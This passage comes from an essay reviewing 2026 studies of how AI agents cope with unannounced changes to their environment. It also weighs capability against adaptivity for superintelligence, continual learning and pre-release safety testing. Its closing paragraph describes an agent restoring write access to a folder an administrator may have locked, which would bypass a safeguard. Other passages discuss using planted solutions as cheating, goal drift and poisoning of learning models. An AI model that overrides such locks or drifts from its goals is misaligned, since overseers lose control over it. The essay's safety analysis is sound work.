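| GRPO, half the tasks changed | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |

Training on ordinary tasks raised both scores but widened the gap between them, which the researchers take as a sign that such training doesn't fix the problem. But the gap in points is misleading here, because an agent that fails at everything has a gap of zero, and the gap grows when both scores improve by the same proportion. Under GRPO, both scores did rise by roughly the same proportion, and the model succeeded about a fifth as often on changed tasks as on familiar ones both before and after training. Under ECHO, that ratio nearly doubled, even though the model never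 trained in a changed environment.

So training for performance on ordinary tasks left relative adaptivity unchanged in one case and improved it considerably in the other. Perhaps learning to predict the terminal's responses helped the model recognize when a response was wrong. That would fit the theorems connecting success with having a model of the environment, but two training runs on a small model aren't enough to establish it.

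Adding changed environments to the training helped more. With the same method and number of training tasks, success on changed tasks rose from 11.1% to 27.6%, with almost no loss on familiar ones. This is expected if varied training produces agents that adapt. Training on the same tasks in both ordinary and changed form raised success slightly further, to 59.8% on familiar tasks and 29.5% on changed ones.

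But the test changes came from the same automated process as the training changes, so the model may partly have learned the kinds of problems that process tends to cause. On the second collection, whose tasks come from a different source, success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%, or to 5.0% with the paired tasks.

The researchers also had the model label each command by its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. Training with these labels raised success on changed tasks to 37.9%. They then added a small reward for when the model followed a failure with a "diagnose" or "revise" label and then tried new fixes. The model used one of those labels soon after 88% of failures, up from 32%, but its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The reward depended on labels and commands, not on whether the diagnosis was right.

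### How new were the changes?

The agent's plan doesn't account for a read-only folder, but the agent's training data probably include thousands of explanations of permission errors, so it may only have to recognize which familiar problem it has. The researchers wanted changes that could happen in practice, and an AI judge rated 72% of them as likely or very likely to happen. The realism of these changes makes the test more useful to anyone who wants to deploy an agent, but it also makes them less novel.

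The changes were also small. Each task had one, and the agent had at most 32 turns to deal with it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how agents would cope with several changes at once or with very long tasks. The changes targeted GPT-5.5's assumptions, but the researchers excluded any that it could never overcome. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model they tested, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released better ones.

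### Newer models and longer streams of tasks

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each agent worked through a series of 16 to 32 tasks in the same simulated workplace and could keep notes from one task to the next. At one to three points in the series, the researchers changed something without announcing it, for example by moving a set of files but keeping the rules for using them.

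Even the best models did much worse on the first task that a change affected. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 81.1 over all tasks but only 50.4 on these first affected tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked second over all tasks, with an average of 77.5, but ninth on the first affected tasks, with 42.1.

Here too, overall performance predicts performance after a change. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from the paper's results, is about 0.84 across all 20 models but only about 0.40 among the twelve that averaged more than 70 overall. This larger and newer set of models shows the same pattern as Singh's, in which competence is a good guide over a wide range but not near the top.

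Most of the loss was temporary. By the fourth affected task, the benefit of experience had almost returned to its earlier level for changes in where things were, but it was still 8.7 points lower for changes in which tools worked. The agents' notes recovered more slowly. Where agents had correctly recorded the old information, they had recorded 21% of the replacement information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth.

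Recovery was less complete in Wang, Lai and colleagues' *AdaExploreBench* (2026), where agents must discover a hidden rule that determines which of four actions is best. Partway through, the rule changes. One factor no longer matters, another takes its place and a third has the opposite effect. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, the six models that had learned something lost 26.9 points on average at the change. By the end, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36% of the episodes that allowed the comparison, the agent described the rule the same way before and after the change.

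The difference is probably due to how clearly the environment reveals the change. An agent that looks for a file in its old location finds nothing there, whereas one that follows an outdated rule just earns somewhat less. Making the agents run more experiments raised the average number of distinct experiments from 34 to 54, but the average score fell by 2 points, so the agents probably needed to choose better experiments.

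### Studies that seem to disagree

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that most of their 15 models did almost as well as usual after changes to the environment such as reordered fields in a database's reply or a different date format. An agent that reads the reply can usually carry on with its original plan, and Singh's selection process would have excluded such changes. The two results are compatible, and Rabanser and colleagues note that they tested only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

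Their finding about faults is harder to reconcile with other work. They made tools fail with a probability of 20% and again found little loss, whereas *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) reports that rejecting even 10% of tool calls noticeably lowered scores, especially on larger tasks. Task length may explain some of the difference. At a 10% failure rate, an agent that makes 5 calls per task will meet a fault about once every two tasks, while one that makes 40 will meet about four per task.

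In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) changed the information that agents received but left the world they acted in unchanged. They removed details or added irrelevant or false ones. Ten models lost 21.8% of their success on average in one set of professional tasks and 26.4% in another. An independent index of general capability predicted these losses only weakly.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest gap in Singh's first collection but the largest loss in Xu's first set, where it fell from 88.0 to 47.0. Both teams used the July release, and Xu's ran it at maximum reasoning effort. An agent can evidently cope well with one kind of disturbance and badly with another. Yet scores with and without the altered information have rank correlations of about 0.65 and 0.98 in the two sets, again calculated from the published results. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) concludes from more than 15,000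 altered tasks that high success in normal conditions does not predict robustness. That conclusion may be right or wrong depending on whether "robustness" means the score after the change or the amount lost.

Agents were also much worse at noticing false information than broken commands. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after succeeding on the unaltered task. In 27 of them, its output never mentioned a possible problem. This sample contains only failures, so it can't be compared directly with Singh's 80%. It seems clear that agents miss false tool descriptions because these produce no error. In tests of another model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by only 5.

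### Changes that would help

An adaptive agent should also take advantage of unexpected opportunities. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by leaving complete solutions where agents would come across them. On a set of terminal tasks, the agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. In a simulation of everyday apps, in 97.5% of attempts GPT-OSS-120B saw a description of a command that would display the solution, but it called the command in only 0.5%.

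The researchers interpret this as a lack of curiosity. An agent might also ignore a file called "solution" because using it would be cheating, which would be to the agent's credit, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-OSS-120B used the terminal solutions in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort and 37% at high effort, and removing a file-editing tool also made agents more likely to look at what they had found. Neither change seems likely to make an agent more willing to cheat.

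Once again, training affected success and responsiveness differently. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the everyday-app tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks. On the app tasks, the app-trained copy succeeded in 44.2% of single attempts, compared with 34.5% for the broadly trained copy, but used the planted solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3%. Given ten attempts at each app task, the broadly trained copy solved slightly more of them.

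## What each criterion implies for superintelligence and safety

Training can make an agent more successful without making it much better at coping with change, so more capable AI will not necessarily be more adaptive. Forecasters often say only that machines will become more "intelligent", but what they can conclude about superintelligence and how to keep advanced systems safe depends on whether they mean more capable or more adaptive.

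### Inevitable or impossible

Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, the best known, is based on performance. It covers any intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* stresses the words "virtually all", because chess programs already far exceed people in one domain. The definition does not require learning, so a large enough table of excellent answers would qualify.

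Wang argues that if intelligence is defined by capability, it is possible, "or even inevitable", for machines to become more intelligent than people. The set of problems that machines can solve keeps growing, with no limit in sight, while the set that people can solve stays roughly the same. This is plausible if one only counts problems, but the machines' set could grow forever without including what a nurse does on a ward. Showing that machines will surpass people in "virtually all domains", as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires, therefore takes a further argument about breadth.

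If intelligence is a set of principles, such as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, Wang reaches the opposite conclusion. Engineers must understand those principles well enough to implement them, so an intelligent machine may solve many problems better than people do, but it will follow principles that people already understand. Animals may follow these principles only in part, so lower intelligence is possible, but Wang sees no room for a higher kind. He would call beings with fundamentally different and incomprehensible principles "artificial gods" and sees no use in discussing them.

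This argument assumes that builders understand what they build. Developers of neural networks often train a network first and then try to find out how it works, so a network could come to think in a way that nobody designed. People might still be able to understand that way of thinking, since they can often follow a proof that they could never have found.

In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018) distinguished a system's learning mechanism from the beliefs and skills it acquires. Skills can grow without limit, but they suggested that the quality of the mechanism has an upper bound "not much higher than the human-level". They called this a hypothesis and supported it mainly by saying that they had seen no solid evidence of a better mechanism.

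### The same principles, a thousand times faster

For Bostrom, speed alone can be enough for superintelligence. A machine that learns by the same principles as a person but takes every step a thousand times as fast could qualify. It would read in 36 seconds a manual that takes the person ten hours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, lists three forms of superintelligence: one that does what a person does but faster, one made up of many smaller intellects, and one that can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Wang's argument concerns only the third form.

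The fast machine is also a problem for Wang's own measure of intelligence, the rate at which a system's problem-solving ability grows. If the person gains 5 points a year from reading, the machine gains 5,000, at least until it runs out of useful books, so by this measure it is a thousand times as intelligent. Wang could make the two equal by measuring growth per step of reasoning instead of per year. But he insists that an intelligent system works in real time, where a late answer loses value, so it would be odd for him to ignore speed.

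Faster processing would help with some tasks more than others. A hospital cart that has to drive to a corridor to check whether it is closed will not get there sooner with a faster processor. But a thousand carts could check a thousand corridors in a morning and copy the results to one another. This could make an enormous practical difference even if no cart used a new principle.

Wang, Liu and Dougherty expect people to understand such systems in principle, however skilled they become, because designers specify how they learn. They conclude that AGI need not lead to an incomprehensible and uncontrollable future. But they also say that knowing the design of NARS, Wang's own system, is not enough to predict how it will process a task, because that depends on its experience. Someone who understands every line of a chess program can still lose to it, because that understanding helps much more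 with repairing the program than with predicting its next move.

The criterion also affects which goals people expect an advanced system to have. Bowen Xu (2024), in *Response to "Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence"*, objects to defining intelligence as serving to maximize reward. He thinks this misleads people into expecting an AGI to pursue a single goal, which might conflict with what people want. NARS has many competing goals, which removes that worry but revives Wang's doubt that an adaptive system would stick to its original goals. For example, a cart meant to deliver medicines on time might derive the goal of keeping the corridors clear, and eventually prioritize that over the deliveries. Wang, Liu and Dougherty acknowledge that this makes it hard to keep the system's behaviour in line with human interests.

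They also doubt that any system could increase both its skill and its rate of learning exponentially. They say supporters of the idea never cite a system that improved itself this way. The estimate that models' efficiency at AI research doubles every three months isn't an example, since it compares successive models that developers built. But if each generation of models helps developers build the next, progress could speed up without any system rewriting itself.

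### Competence without learning

The engineer K. Eric Drexler considers this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that definitions like Bostrom's confuse learning with competence. People call a child intelligent because of how well the child learns, and an expert intelligent because of what the expert can do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming long-term memories, we would still recognize the expert's solutions as brilliant.

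Learning and competence usually come together in people, but software developers routinely separate them. Each released version of a program can stay fixed, and an agent that learned from rewards can do its job without receiving more.

Drexler thinks the distinction is crucial for controlling AI. If competence required continued learning, every highly competent system would have to keep changing, and might become unstable. If it does not, a hospital can use a superb diagnostic service that retains nothing from one patient to the next. To improve the service, developers can collect data from many copies, train a new version centrally, test it and release it. Drexler proposes to meet every demand for general intelligence with a pool of such services, including services that develop new ones. In a later post, *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, he adds that developers can control what the systems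 learn by filtering the data.

Drexler is right about the engineering, as today's frozen language models show. But a frozen model still adapts within its context, and the effects last if it can keep notes. The theorems about memory show that an agent has to keep track of its history if it must act differently in situations that look the same, which limits the separation further. Drexler's argument therefore works best for bounded services, such as translating a document, and less well for an agent that runs a hospital ward for a year.

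In Drexler's scheme, most of the adaptivity belongs to the development process. He accepts this, and describes general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. The scheme is safer because people can test what the process has learned before anyone uses it, but only as long as developers are willing to wait for the tests.

### The pressure to learn in use

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that a system should keep learning after release if it still receives a reliable measure of its success and its environment is too complex to master beforehand. They exempt cases such as checkers, where a program has already solved the game, so there is nothing left to learn. In other cases, they say, a system that stops learning at release gets worse as the world changes, until someone notices and retrains it.

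Their examples show why companies are interested in continuous learning. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions they accept. This learning led it to make 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its system for matching drivers with passengers learn from live results, and earned over $30 million more a year. Retraining the systems every night might have achieved much of this, so the figures don't establish the value of continuous learning by itself. Still, they give competitors a reason to update their own systems more often.

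Cursor Tab also shows that Drexler's scheme can be hard to distinguish from continual learning. Its developers collect data centrally and release new versions, as he recommends, but each cycle takes only one and a half to two hours. At twelve releases a day, a model that underwent a two-week safety evaluation would be 168 versions out of date by the end.

In response to safety concerns about systems that keep learning, Behdin and colleagues argue that fixed systems are no safer, because they either degrade dangerously or need people to intervene. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over if the learner misbehaves. Lyft tested its system by alternating between the new and old policies in live use. This approach is reasonable where mistakes are minor and reversible, such as a bad suggestion that a programmer can ignore, but a fallback policy can't undo a wrong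 dose of medicine.

### What a test before release covers

Wang distinguishes systems whose designers completely determine their behaviour from systems that get most of their knowledge, including moral knowledge, from experience after they start running. He calls design "nature" and experience "nurture", and says people cannot and should not regulate the two types of system in the same way.

A simple example supports him. If a thousand hospitals use identical fixed carts, one careful test covers them all, as long as the buildings are similar. If each cart learns from its own hospital, there may be a thousand different carts by the end of the year. Updating the carts centrally avoids this problem, but it returns if a frozen model keeps separate notes in each hospital, because the model passed its test without them.

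Even a fixed model can gain abilities after release. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) give the example of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that matched larger reasoning models through a new way of using more computing power on each answer. Users can also add tools or restricted data that the developer never had. Goemans and colleagues therefore expect pre-release evaluations to become a less effective safeguard. They also think continual learning will be a problem, though mostly in the future. A model that was safe at release could become unsafe if malicious users fed it bad data or if new learning overwrote its safety training.

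Such a change can be hard to detect. *Thomson* (2026), on further training of existing models, explains that testers have to establish what changed from the starting version as well as how good the result is, and that the model may get worse at tasks the chosen benchmarks don't measure. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that each update to a robot's model may cause "safety drift" that nobody notices until something fails, and that exhaustive retesting is impractical.

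Suppose an update raises the chance that a cart fails to give way to a wheelchair from 1 in 10,000 encounters to 1 in 1,000. A retest with 500 encounters has a 61% chance of finding no failures. If the hospital's carts meet 2,000 wheelchairs a day, monitoring will reveal about two failures a day, but only after those failures have put patients at risk.

*Physical AI* (2026) recommends a middle course for robots, in which developers collect experience during use but update the model offline. They then test it on old tasks, new tasks and safety constraints, and redeploy it only if it meets standards set beforehand. This is close to Drexler's scheme, and gives up some speed of adaptation so that each deployed version has been tested.

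Developers also need to keep their safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on safety cases for advanced AI for concentrating on tests before release and a limited "deployment window", while largely neglecting safety over the rest of the system's life. Engineers in fields such as aerospace treat testing before release as only one step in a longer process. The criticism applies to fixed systems too, since their tools and surroundings change, but a system that keeps learning gives developers a reason to revise the safety case even when nothing around it changes.

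### Power by any other name

One can reply that safety depends on what a system can do, whatever people call intelligence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) answers that this overstates Bostrom's assumption, unless "intelligence" simply means a certain kind of power, in which case the assumption is trivial. MIRI argues that we should be concerned mainly with the power that autonomous machines could have.

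This seems right about the harm a system can do today. If someone asked Block's lookup machine how to build a weapon, its stored instructions would be as dangerous as an expert's. Wang's denial of superintelligence is not reassuring, because a machine with human-level intelligence in his sense and vastly greater skill could do as much damage as a superintelligent one.

Adaptivity still matters for predicting what a system will be able to do later. In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009, not the later book of the same title), Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position to the ingenuity of human brains, which made technology and science possible. People accumulated that knowledge over many generations, so an observer who had measured only what they could do in the Stone Age would have badly underestimated what they could eventually do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accordingly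 recommends testing how systems perform in unfamiliar conditions, along with abilities such as sustained planning and working with less supervision.

Adaptivity also affects whether safeguards hold. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, an agent that found a folder unexpectedly read-only could succeed by restoring write access. If an administrator had locked the folder on purpose, the same action would have bypassed a safeguard. An agent that keeps repeating its failed command is less useful but easier to contain.
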